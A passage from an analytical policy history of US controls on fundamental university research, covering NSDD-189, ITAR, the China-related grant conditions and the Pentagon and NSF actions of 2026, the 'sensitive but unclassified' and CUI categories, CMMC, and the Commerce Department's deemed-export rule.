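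A directive is also weaker than a law. Any president can revoke it, Congress can override it, and a university ordinarily cannot sue an agency for ignoring it. This one also protects only some research. Branscomb read it generously, arguing that in principle it covered fundamental, nonproprietary work in corporate laboratories as well. The definition supports him, since it depends on publication and not on the employer. But the ban on other restrictions applies only to federally funded work. Privately funded research is covered at most by the general aim of openness, and that aim appears under a statement of purpose limited to federally funded research.

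### Reaffirmations and contract clauses

Satellite research showed how much restriction the exception could allow. In the late 1990s Congress put all satellites, including those used for research, under the ITAR. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), a handout from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, describes the result. Under the ITAR only the published data counted as fundamental research, while the hardware and methods counted as military technology. A university might need a licence for every foreign student who worked on a scientific satellite. To apply, it first had to register as a provider of defence services or equipment, which COGR thought amounted to conceding that its work was not fundamental. Some faculty members were declining to speak at conferences abroad or to receive foreign colleagues. Access restrictions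 had also appeared in NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence.

COGR wanted the government to reaffirm NSDD-189 and to declare that the directive exempted university satellite research from the ITAR. The reaffirmation was easier to grant. After the attacks of 11 September had increased the pressure for secrecy, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed in a letter of 1 November 2001 that the directive remained in effect. But the directive makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, and the ITAR rests on a statute, so reaffirming the directive also reaffirmed the exception that had allowed the ITAR to cover this research.

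Contracts were the other way to get around the rule. In 2004 the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR published a survey in which 20 universities logged 138 instances of restrictive clauses in research awards over about six months. Most of these clauses required a sponsor's approval before publication or limited the role of foreign nationals. Many came through companies, which copied the terms of their own government contracts into subcontracts with universities. The sample was not random, and the figure is hard to interpret without the total number of awards. But the survey does show that contracting officers were still asking for the kind of control that DeLauer had given up 20 years earlier. A second survey, in 2007 and 2008, found the clauses still in use.

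The Pentagon responded with two nearly identical memorandums, in 2008 and 2010. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes the second at length. In it, Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the armed services that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, and that they should not structure or manage unclassified awards in ways that would make them subject to export controls or to limits on publication or foreign researchers. This instruction went further than the directive because it required officials to keep research out of the exception where they could.

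In another respect, Carter's memorandum weakened the protection for fundamental research. Reagan's directive allowed restrictions only where statutes provided for them, whereas Carter's memorandum allowed any required by "federal statutes, regulations, or executive orders." An agency can write a regulation, and a president can quickly issue an executive order, without a new law from Congress. Aftergood could not tell what had prompted the memorandum, but the surveys suggest it was partly because the people drafting contracts were not following the policy.

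### Conditions on people and partners

Since 2018 the government has used the exception much more, mainly out of concern about China. Researchers may still publish their results, but to get federal money they must disclose their foreign ties and avoid certain partners. The table shows the main steps. Most of it follows AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), and the last row comes from *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent to researchers on 8 July 2026.

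| Date | Basis | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2019 | Statute, Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act | The Pentagon must work with universities on research security and publish a list of problematic foreign institutions. |
| January 2021 | Presidential memorandum, NSPM-33 | Agencies must strengthen protection against foreign interference. Later guidance requires security programmes at universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds. |
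| Fiscal 2021 | Statute | Applicants to every federal research agency must disclose their sources of funding. |
| 2022 | Statute, the CHIPS and Science Act | Researchers must certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". |
| July 2023 | Pentagon policy | Officials review proposals for fundamental research for security risk. |
| Fiscal 2025 | Statute | The Pentagon may not fund universities' fundamental research in collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list. |
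| January 2026 | Pentagon memorandum | Funded researchers may not collaborate with, or use equipment from, companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. |
| Fiscal 2027 (planned) | NSF policy | NSF money may not pay for collaboration with entities on several government lists. |

A law that forbids the Pentagon to fund joint research with a named institution fits the directive's exception exactly. It is less clear whether the exception covers conditions that agencies set themselves. An agency can argue that Congress gave it general power to set the terms of its grants, but if that is enough, the exception covers almost any condition and the ban on restricting "conduct" forbids little.

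The government has not repudiated the directive. The law firm Mayer Brown's overview, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), calls it "still-current" but finds that officials now doubt its premise that open university research is a strategic advantage. NSPM-33, which Donald Trump issued in the last week of his first term and the Biden administration carried out, keeps openness as an aim and adds duties to discourage misappropriation and protect taxpayers' money. Congressional investigators argue that joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships pass American know-how to the Chinese military.

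Their evidence has some of the gaps that Corson's panel found in 1982. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. According to Mayer Brown, they noted that 31 of the professor's roughly 58 papers acknowledging Energy Department support were written with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. This shows that federal money supported work with a centre the government distrusts, but since anyone can read a published paper, it does not show that the centre learned anything it could not have got from the journals. The stronger concern is that collaborators pick up know-how by working together, which counting papers does not measure.

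### The China Initiative and its effects

The Justice Department began enforcing disclosure rules through criminal prosecution under the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The initiative's stated targets were economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but many of the cases against academics were about failing to tell a funding agency about Chinese money or appointments. Prosecutors won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about such ties. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. When the department ended the programme, it said that it had found no sign of bias in the prosecutions but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

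Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the programme's last months and just after. Some 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about 45 percent of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and there are no earlier survey results for comparison. Still, when scientists who have won federal grants want to avoid applying again, that directly harms the agencies the rules were supposed to protect.

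The number of papers co-authored by American and Chinese researchers also fell, by 20 percent between 2017 and 2024, according to a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. Hu (2026) cites the report in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper. The pandemic and China's own restrictions came in the same years, so American policy may not explain the whole drop.

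### The Pentagon's audit

In 2025 the House tried to go further with the SAFE Research Act, which would have barred federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. The American Physical Society and the AAU opposed it, arguing that it was so broad it would hinder American research. Congress left it out of the defence bill that December (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). Negotiators also cut a Senate provision that would have stopped any university with Pentagon research money from contracting with certain foreign countries and entities. They extended the existing limit on joint research for a year and let the Pentagon keep granting waivers case by case.

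The Pentagon then used its existing powers to press universities. In July 2026 it updated the Section 1286 list to 130 institutions, most of them Chinese and a few Iranian or Russian. In August it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships and end the problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing their funding. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, reported that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had "zero tolerance" for partnerships that compromised national security.

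Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, replied that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that the council had helped draw up the first version of the list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research with the listed institutions. She feared that officials would now hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

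By 19 October all 30 had complied. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), a report based on the department's own announcement, gives a total of more than 80 terminations and similar actions. Some were precautionary and involved institutions that were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, and Joseph Jewell, an assistant secretary, commended them for not "settling for minimum compliance". The Pentagon did not describe what the partnerships had been working on or claim that any of them had leaked anything. The audit therefore shows that the threat of losing funds gets universities to end partnerships, including some the government had not named, but not how much danger the partnerships posed.

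### The National Science Foundation's ban

NSF's ban matters more for open science than the Pentagon's because NSF exists to support fundamental research in every field. Until now, it has approved projects with flagged institutions case by case (Quaggin 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The July plan bars senior researchers on an NSF award from working on the funded project with a restricted entity or its employees. During the award, they also may not hold a post at such an entity or take research money from it. The plan does not stop them from publishing, or from writing a paper with a colleague at a listed university if NSF does not fund the work.

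NSF gave two reasons. It concluded that measures to reduce the risk were not enough, because the government had already found that these entities' behaviour warranted restrictions. It also said that a rule in line with the Pentagon's would be more consistent and easier for universities to administer. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* tells staff that the lists come from the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State and War. The university received $37.3 million from NSF in fiscal 2026, and the notice presents compliance as a condition of keeping such funding.

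Hu objects that the lists were never meant for this. The Entity List governs exports, and American export rules do not cover published fundamental research. The list of Chinese military companies concerns the Pentagon's supply chain. This description is largely right, but a funding agency may set stricter terms than export law does. If anything prevents NSF from doing so, it is NSDD-189, and whether it does depends on how much the word "statutes" covers.

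American universities focused on the drafting. In August NSF was also consulting on a rewrite of its general grant rules, which would include the ban. In a letter included in Northwestern University's *Comments on U.S. National Science Foundation Proposal/Award Information* (2026), the AAU accepted the aim of keeping out malign foreign influence. But it complained that universities would have to certify that their senior researchers did not belong to malign talent programmes, even though a researcher might conceal membership from them. The American Council on Education (2026) objected that the draft defined those programmes more broadly than Congress had, in line with a rule that the White House budget office was proposing for all federal grants.

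NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the rewrite and published a revised version on 28 October. FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, welcomed several of the changes. NSF had returned to the statutory definitions, tied the ban to named lists, and kept protection for researchers attending international conferences and exchanges that involve open scientific information. Other groups remained dissatisfied. McKenzie (2026) called the proposal "watered-down" in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* on 4 December, but reported warnings that it could still complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. NSF plans to introduce the ban during fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

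## Whether to have a category between open and secret

NSDD-189 recognised only classified research and unrestricted research. A year earlier, Reagan had signed NSDD-145, which covered a category in between, "sensitive but unclassified" information. The government wants to restrict this information although it does not meet the test for classification. The category could cover almost anything on a government computer, whereas the gray area that Corson's panel had proposed was for a few university projects.

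### The mosaic argument

Officials argued that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. In NSDD-145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), Reagan wrote that unclassified information "often can reveal highly classified and other sensitive information when taken in aggregate". Suppose one database lists the parts a contractor has ordered, another its engineers' travel, and a third the days when a test range is closed. Someone who combined them might work out when the military planned to test a missile.

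People could already do this in a library, but computer searches made it much faster. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) describes a Pentagon paper of September 1984, which claimed, without citing evidence, that databases saved Soviet military industries years of research and millions of rubles. The Pentagon paper recommended screening every proposed entry and keeping sensitive government information out of public databases, or restricting that information to American and allied defence contractors. The Pentagon had better evidence a year later, when it reported how much unclassified material the Soviets collected.

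The mosaic argument has no obvious stopping point, because almost any fact could be a piece of some mosaic. It also does not show that the government needed a new category. Reagan's 1982 order on classification already let officials consider the damage a disclosure could do in the context of other information, so they could classify a revealing combination. But to restrict the separate pieces, they had to keep them from every American without a clearance. A middle category would have let officials restrict the pieces while still allowing those Americans to see them.

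### NSDD-145 and the National Security Agency

The idea of a category between open and secret began in 1977, when President Carter, worried about Soviet interception of telephone calls, ordered agencies to protect unclassified communications that would be useful to an adversary. According to *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, the Commerce Department's part of the work suffered because nobody had defined "sensitive" or "useful" in a way that department heads could apply.

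NSDD-145, signed on 17 September 1984, extended the policy to computers. Agencies had to protect systems holding sensitive unclassified information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage to national security. The directive did not say who could read or publish the information on those systems. The controversy at first was over who would be in charge. The directive made the head of the NSA "national manager", with power to approve all security standards for government computers. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that had been setting such standards under a 1965 law, could now issue only those that a Cabinet-level group approved. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy group's history of the dispute, quotes an internal NSA memorandum saying the agency had "engineered" the directive.

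In GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors called the directive a positive step but warned that civilian agencies might read "sensitive" broadly or narrowly. In February 1986 the NSA's director, William Odom, wrote to Congress that each agency would have to decide for itself.

### The Poindexter memorandum

On 29 October 1986 the national security adviser defined sensitive information as any information whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests" (Poindexter 1986, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*). Those interests included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information, and the list was explicitly incomplete. The new definition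 dropped NSDD-145's requirement that the possible harm be to national security. The head of each agency would decide what qualified, and the policy also applied to contractors.

Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition was "totally inclusionary" and covered any data that anyone would spend money on. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that Congress later passed.

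The White House neither published nor announced the memorandum. The public first heard of it on 11 November, when Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, spoke at an information industry convention in New York. Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987) quotes her as saying that the question was not whether to protect information but "where will the controls be applied?" The Office of Technology Assessment, using a draft transcript, gives different wording and thought she had meant to reassure her listeners that the controls were aimed at Soviet access. Her listeners took her remarks as a threat, and Jack Simpson, whose company ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, recalled that everyone was asking how they could turn customers away and police their own systems.

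Around the same time, representatives of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA visited commercial database companies and asked how they might place controls on their subscribers. The press also reported a classified Air Force study of ways to limit foreign access to databases.

Officials replied that critics had misread the policy. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, said that it created no new category of classification, and a colleague said that it affected only the Pentagon's own databases and communications links. The policy's text partly supports them, since it did not mention commercial databases and applied only to agencies and their contractors. But NSDD-145 had also directed officials to identify sensitive information in private hands and "encourage" its owners to protect it, and a company that the FBI has just visited may not feel free to refuse.

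Simpson told Congress that unclassified information did not undergo a "magical transformation" when someone typed it into a computer. This is a good answer to the claim that a single document becomes more dangerous in a database, but it is weaker against the mosaic argument, which is about what a search can assemble from many documents.

Librarians objected mainly to deciding which readers could see sensitive material, and wanted the government to classify it instead. Free Government Information's *Hearing On Sensitive But Not Classified Information (1987)* quotes the introduction to a federal library commission's hearing in May 1987. Officials preferred that libraries use their own judgement about releasing the material to foreigners. They said classification would be slow and expensive for everyone and would keep the information from Americans too.

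### Withdrawal and the Computer Security Act

In January 1987 Representatives Jack Brooks and Dan Glickman introduced H.R. 145, a bill to give the civilian standards bureau control over the security of unclassified government computers. Brooks called the two White House policies "an unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society".

By then Poindexter had lost his post over secret arms sales to Iran. His successor, Frank Carlucci, negotiated with the committees handling the bill and rescinded the memorandum on 16 March 1987. Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, told Brooks by letter the next day. Physics Today linked the withdrawal to the arms scandal as well as to the opposition, because an official inquiry had just criticised the administration's obsession with secrecy. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that protests alone could have stopped the memorandum.

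NSDD-145 itself remained in force, and the NSA kept its leading role until Reagan signed Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) on 8 January 1988. The Act made the standards bureau responsible for security standards covering sensitive information in most federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable for civilian needs. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote that the Act cancelled NSDD-145's authority over unclassified systems. The NSA kept its authority over classified systems, and the Act exempted certain military and intelligence systems from the bureau's standards. Agencies still had to send their security plans to the NSA for comment.

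The Act's definition of sensitive information was nearly as wide as Poindexter's. It covered anything whose loss or misuse could harm "the national interest or the conduct of Federal programs", as well as personal privacy. Congress made this breadth tolerable by limiting the label's effect. Under section 8, nothing in the Act authorised an agency to withhold information from someone who requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, or to restrict information that was privately owned or already public. Agencies therefore had to secure computers that held sensitive information and gained no new power to keep it from readers. But section 8 limited only the Act, so an agency could still look elsewhere for authority to restrict information.

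Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association called the law "a tremendous step forward" (Agres, 1988, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*). But EPIC argues that a 1989 agreement between the NSA and the standards bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the NSA back much of the authority that Congress had taken away. The NSA's separate dealings with academic cryptographers had already made outsiders suspicious of its role.

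### Return under a new name

The attacks of September 2001 revived the category. The Bush administration told agencies to consider withholding sensitive but unclassified information if they had a "sound legal basis" (Congressional Research Service, 2006). This reversed the Clinton administration's presumption in favour of disclosure. The label alone did not exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act, but some agencies argued that it did. In 2002 Congress also replaced the 1987 approach to sensitive information with a law requiring agencies to rate the sensitivity of everything they held.

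Agencies eventually devised more than 100 markings of their own, such as "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". The same marking could mean different things in different departments, so officials sometimes could not tell whether they were allowed to share a document. In May 2008 President Bush tried to standardise the labels for information that agencies shared about terrorism. The White House's *Designation and Sharing of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2008) made CUI the "single, categorical designation" for most of that information.

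President Obama replaced that plan with Executive Order 13556 in November 2010 and extended the single label across the executive branch. The order was partly a reform in favour of openness. To control information, an agency must now point to a law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for it, and can no longer act merely because it foresees some harm. The National Archives keeps a public register of the permitted categories. If there is significant doubt about whether information qualifies, the agency must leave it unmarked. The order's weak point is that it accepts a regulation as grounds for control, as did Ashton Carter's memorandum on fundamental research the same year.

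### University contracts and the Pentagon's certification rules

CUI reaches a university mainly through its contracts. A sponsor may hand over controlled data, such as a weapon's performance figures, or the contract may require controls on some of the results. Research that a university is free to publish should not normally produce CUI. But a university that accepts controls on the results may lose the protection of NSDD-189.

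The Pentagon requires any university that handles its controlled unclassified information (CUI) to secure its computers to Special Publication 800-171, and it enforces that requirement. The standard was written by NIST, the civilian agency that Congress chose in 1987 to keep the military out of unclassified computing.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check whether contractors follow such rules. Its second level tracks the NIST standard for CUI. In the first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase would have required many of them to be certified by an outside assessor, starting on 10 November 2026.

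The Pentagon suspended the second phase in July 2026. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reported that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work, and that by one estimate it would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that self-assessments would continue. The NIST standard still applies, so universities must still protect the information, although the outside inspection is suspended.

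In the Pentagon's review, universities asked for more than a delay. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

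### The two designs compared

The table compares classification with two versions of the middle category. The classification column follows the 2009 executive order, and the last column follows the 2010 order and the 2016 regulation that put it into effect.

| | Classification | Poindexter memorandum (1986) | CUI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Officials with specific authority to classify | The head of each agency | Agency staff, and contractors on an agency's instructions, within the registered categories |
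| Test | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security | Disclosure or loss could harm any federal interest | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits control |
| Time limit | Normally 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information, with some exceptions | None | No fixed limit; agencies should end controls that are no longer needed |
| Appeal | People with access can challenge the decision and appeal to an interagency panel | None | People with access can challenge the label at the agency, and disputes can go on to the National Archives |

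CUI corrects the worst faults of the 1986 version, but its test is whether a rule exists, so an official can correctly label information whose disclosure would harm nobody. Under either system, the right of appeal is also less useful to scientists than it looks, because only people who already have the information can use it. A researcher who wants to see a document must rely on the Freedom of Information Act.

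### The case for a middle category and the evidence that it spreads

The best argument for a middle category, which officials made to the librarians, is that without one, an official worried about a document may classify it, and most Americans would then lose access. A milder control can keep the document from a foreign rival while American companies go on using it. NASA used such a control in the 1980s, when it screened everyone who asked to subscribe to its technical briefs and refused foreigners and their American representatives. Soviet designers had relied on NASA papers, so the screening may well have done some good. The CIA's deputy director told NASA's administrator that he was very encouraged by NASA's willingness to limit Soviet access.

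Congress has also shown that the test for restricting unclassified information can be narrow. In 1981 it let the Secretary of Energy restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, but only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage. Some information, such as medical and tax records, plainly needs protection even if no foreign government wants it.

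Controls of this kind have nevertheless tended to grow. The grounds for restriction widened from communications useful to an adversary in 1977 to any federal interest in 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that NASA's screening might have served economic competitiveness as well as security. According to Physics Today, the government used even the narrow nuclear law, together with export rules, to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of scientific conferences. A 1985 Harvard report, whose introduction The Harvard Crimson printed, found that prepublication review had reached several agencies and research fields with no connection to national security.

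The number of labels is weaker evidence, because it does not show how many documents carried them, and some labels came from laws that protect privacy. But officials have an incentive to use them freely, because marking a document has almost no downside for them, while releasing one that later causes trouble can damage a career. The 2010 order reduced the confusion without changing that incentive, and the National Archives' register still lists more than 100 categories of information that agencies may control.

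## Deciding which foreign researchers may take part: the deemed-export rule

Grant conditions and CUI markings apply to a laboratory because it accepts money or data from the government. The deemed-export rule applies to both companies and universities, regardless of who funds their research.

In 1994 the Commerce Department dropped the condition that the speaker had to know or intend that the information would go abroad, so a release to a foreign colleague now counts as an export whether or not the colleague returns home. Companies had asked for clearer wording, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004).

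### Four questions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Its current regulatory text, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and the guidance in its *Deemed Export FAQs* together require a university or employer to answer four questions.

1. Is the knowledge controlled technology? "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It usually needs a licence only if it appears on the Commerce Control List. The rule also covers source code, but not the machine-readable object code that a computer runs.
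2. Would the foreign person actually receive it? A release occurs when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.
3. What is the person's nationality? The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. For everyone else, Commerce looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Indian engineer who has settled permanently in Britain counts as British. The university needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.
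4. Does an exclusion apply? The EAR do not cover information that is already published, that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, or that a university teaches in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory.

A sensible university would start with the fourth question, because if the information is excluded, it falls outside the EAR and the university doesn't need to look up the technology or check the researcher's citizenship.

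A researcher's employer can matter as much as their nationality. If an Indian scientist is on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, Commerce treats a release to the scientist as a release to that organisation. The ITAR, which governs arms exports, is stricter about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, it treats a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship.

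### One student and two contracts

Suppose a doctoral student from China, in the United States on a student visa, grows a harmless bacterium in a 250-litre fermenter and plans to publish the results. A weapons programme could use such a machine to grow pathogens, and in 2004 the control list covered technology for fermenters of 20 litres or more. Suppose also that the university would need a licence to send this technology to China.

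The student's results come from fundamental research, so everyone in the laboratory can discuss them freely. But the exclusion does not cover controlled technology about the machine that someone releases to the student for the research. The manufacturer's manual counts as published if anyone can obtain it, but if it is confidential, the university has to determine whether it contains "use" technology, which the EAR define as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing".

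Commerce takes the "and" literally. Its older guidance, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, explains that information is "use" technology for this purpose only if it covers all six activities. Even then, Commerce controls only the part of it responsible for the performance that put the machine on the list. Instructions that would not help someone copy or improve the machine probably need no licence, unless the work relates directly to weapons. But a list entry can name a single activity, such as repair, so the university still has to read the entry for its own equipment.

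The student can therefore probably run the fermenter without a licence. But if the manufacturer's engineer hands over unpublished drawings and explains how to rebuild the machine, the university might need a licence, even if every result of the project will appear in a journal.

Suppose a company offers to pay for the project but demands the right to approve the student's papers. The research still counts as fundamental if the company may only delay a paper temporarily to protect a patent or check it for confidential information the company supplied. If the company can block the results for other reasons, the student is no longer free to publish them, and they become subject to the EAR. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns that giving a sponsor broad approval rights can have this effect.

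The university does not automatically need a licence when it loses the exclusion. Growth rates for a harmless bacterium are unlikely to be on the control list, so the student could probably carry on. But if the project had found a better way to build fermenters, the supervisor might need a licence before showing the student the data, even though only the contract had changed. If the company later gave up its veto, the exclusion would apply again.

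A government sponsor can have the same effect by reserving the right to block publication or by barring foreigners from the project. A university that accepted the restrictive clauses AAU and COGR found in research awards could therefore also need export licences for its own foreign students.

### The Inspector General's case for a tighter rule

Congress had ordered the inspectors general of several departments to assess export controls every year until 2007. For the 2004 review, Commerce's inspectors visited nine leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Most of the universities had not considered that a foreign researcher who learned to use controlled equipment might be receiving controlled technology. At least two had fermenters of 250 litres or more, in facilities usually open to any student or employee.

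The inspectors also looked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce. One of its laboratories had about 45 foreign guest researchers and an export-controlled five-axis machine tool, a type that can make precision missile parts. It was unclear which researchers could get to the machine or its manual.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General proposed two changes to the rule. The first would have had Commerce consider a person's country of birth instead of their most recent citizenship or residency. The second would have changed "and" to "or" in the definition of "use", so that information about any one of the six activities would have met the definition. The office also proposed correcting the official guidance on government review of papers and on students working in laboratories.

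There was a serious security argument for these changes. Corson's panel had concluded that know-how passes mainly between people who work together for a long time, and Commerce's own guidance describes no method of disclosing it as more effective. Yet the rule did little to control learning of this kind. Hardly any student learns to install, repair, overhaul and refurbish a machine as well as run it, so the inspectors had good reason to call the control's purpose "almost unobtainable" under the existing definition. A definition meant to stop someone from copying a fermenter also does nothing about a person who only wants to learn how to grow pathogens in one.

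The argument for considering birthplace was that people could avoid screening by changing passports. An employer needed a licence before sharing controlled technology with an Iranian who came straight to the United States, but usually not with one who had first become a Canadian citizen. The State Department had warned the Commerce Department in 1998 that people from countries that sponsored terrorism might travel on European passports.

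The inspectors also distrusted the exclusion for research intended for publication. Anyone could say they meant to publish and then decide not to, after a foreign colleague had already learned what the research had to teach. Some journals had begun to screen papers for dangerous detail after the attacks of September 2001, but they too would see a paper only after the foreign colleague had done the work.

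There was much less evidence that any of this had caused harm. The inspectors had seen ways that leaks could happen at universities but had found no actual leaks there. Their most concrete case was in industry. A small defence contractor had not applied for a licence before letting a South African work on two military projects involving controlled sensors and alloys. The contractor had assumed that the contracts would identify any controlled technology.

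The licensing record was also hard to interpret. Commerce handled about 846 deemed-export applications in fiscal 2003, more than 60 percent of them from four companies. It approved 777 and rejected 9. In October 2001 the CIA had stopped reviewing these applications because its checks had turned up so little. Commerce then searched a CIA database itself and found no adverse information about anyone, although the FBI's name checks did find some.

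This might mean that the foreign researchers posed little risk, or that employers applied only for people they expected to be approved. Commerce also attached conditions to many licences, such as limits on which computers a person could use, but never inspected laboratories to check compliance. One of the inspectors' stronger points was that nobody could say how well the system worked.

### The universities' objections

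Commerce generally accepted the recommendations at first, and its senior officials agreed that the definition of "use" should say "and/or". Universities were alarmed. COGR and AAU argued in their joint *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) that the new reading "eviscerates" the exclusion for fundamental research. Common instruments such as GPS equipment were on the control list, so campuses would have to find out which of their equipment was controlled and keep unlicensed foreigners away from it, while shops could sell the same equipment without such checks.

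Commerce used a notice of 28 March 2005, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005), to ask the public about the likely effects. It received 311 comments, including submissions from 88 academic institutions and 22 companies. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) summarises them and gives Commerce's reply.

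Almost all commenters opposed the birthplace test. Companies feared that it would force them to break anti-discrimination and privacy laws in the United States and abroad. Many commenters thought it unfair because people choose a citizenship but not where they are born. Universities objected that, under the proposed definition of "use", a foreign student might need a licence merely to operate an instrument. Many also complained that the inspectors had given no evidence that the changes would make the country safer.

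The commenters often said how many foreigners they employed or taught, but generally not how many of their instruments had controlled "use" technology, so it was impossible to estimate how many new licences the change would require. Some companies expected little effect because they already read the definition as if it said "or".

### The withdrawal of May 2006

On 31 May 2006 Commerce withdrew the proposals and kept both existing tests. It reasoned that someone who knows all six parts of "use" could copy or improve a machine, which was the danger the definition had addressed during the Cold War. It also argued that changing one word would produce many more applications without a matching gain in security. This was a fair defence of the definition's original purpose, but it did not answer the concern about people who want only to operate a machine.

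Commerce also held that a person's new citizenship or residency is better evidence of allegiance than their birthplace. This is persuasive for someone who has emigrated for good, but less so for someone who keeps an Iranian passport alongside a Canadian one. The State Department already asked employers for all of a foreign worker's current nationalities, and Commerce could have done the same without asking where anyone was born.

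The universities had defeated both proposals, but they lost a broader argument about NSDD-189. Commerce held that the results of fundamental research are free of export controls, but that a laboratory may need a licence to release controlled technology to a foreigner while doing the research. It relied on the directive's exception for statutes, citing the Export Administration Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

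The first of those acts had expired in August 2001, and the government was using emergency powers from the second to keep the EAR in force. Commerce had in effect adopted the broad reading of the exception that Branscomb had worried about in 1985. Under that reading, the directive protects a foreign student's right to hear about the results but not to receive all the information needed to produce them.

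### Two more reviews

In December 2006, *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed "a significant but unquantifiable cost". Such a cost may be real, but it is hard to weigh against the contribution of foreign researchers, which GAO also called substantial. GAO urged the agencies to assess where universities were vulnerable and to improve their guidance.

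GAO had also found that officials were increasingly adding restrictions, including bans on releasing unclassified information, to contracts for work that universities considered fundamental. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) complained that the auditors had buried this finding and proposed nothing to discourage the practice. The complaint was justified, because such clauses help create the export problems the auditors were investigating.

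Commerce had meanwhile passed the larger questions, including whether to abolish the rule, to a Deemed Export Advisory Committee chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee published *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*, which recommended replacing the system with a simpler one. The committee wanted outside experts to review the list of controlled technologies every year so that the government could protect fewer of them more strictly. Under its proposal, organisations with good internal controls could qualify for easier treatment.

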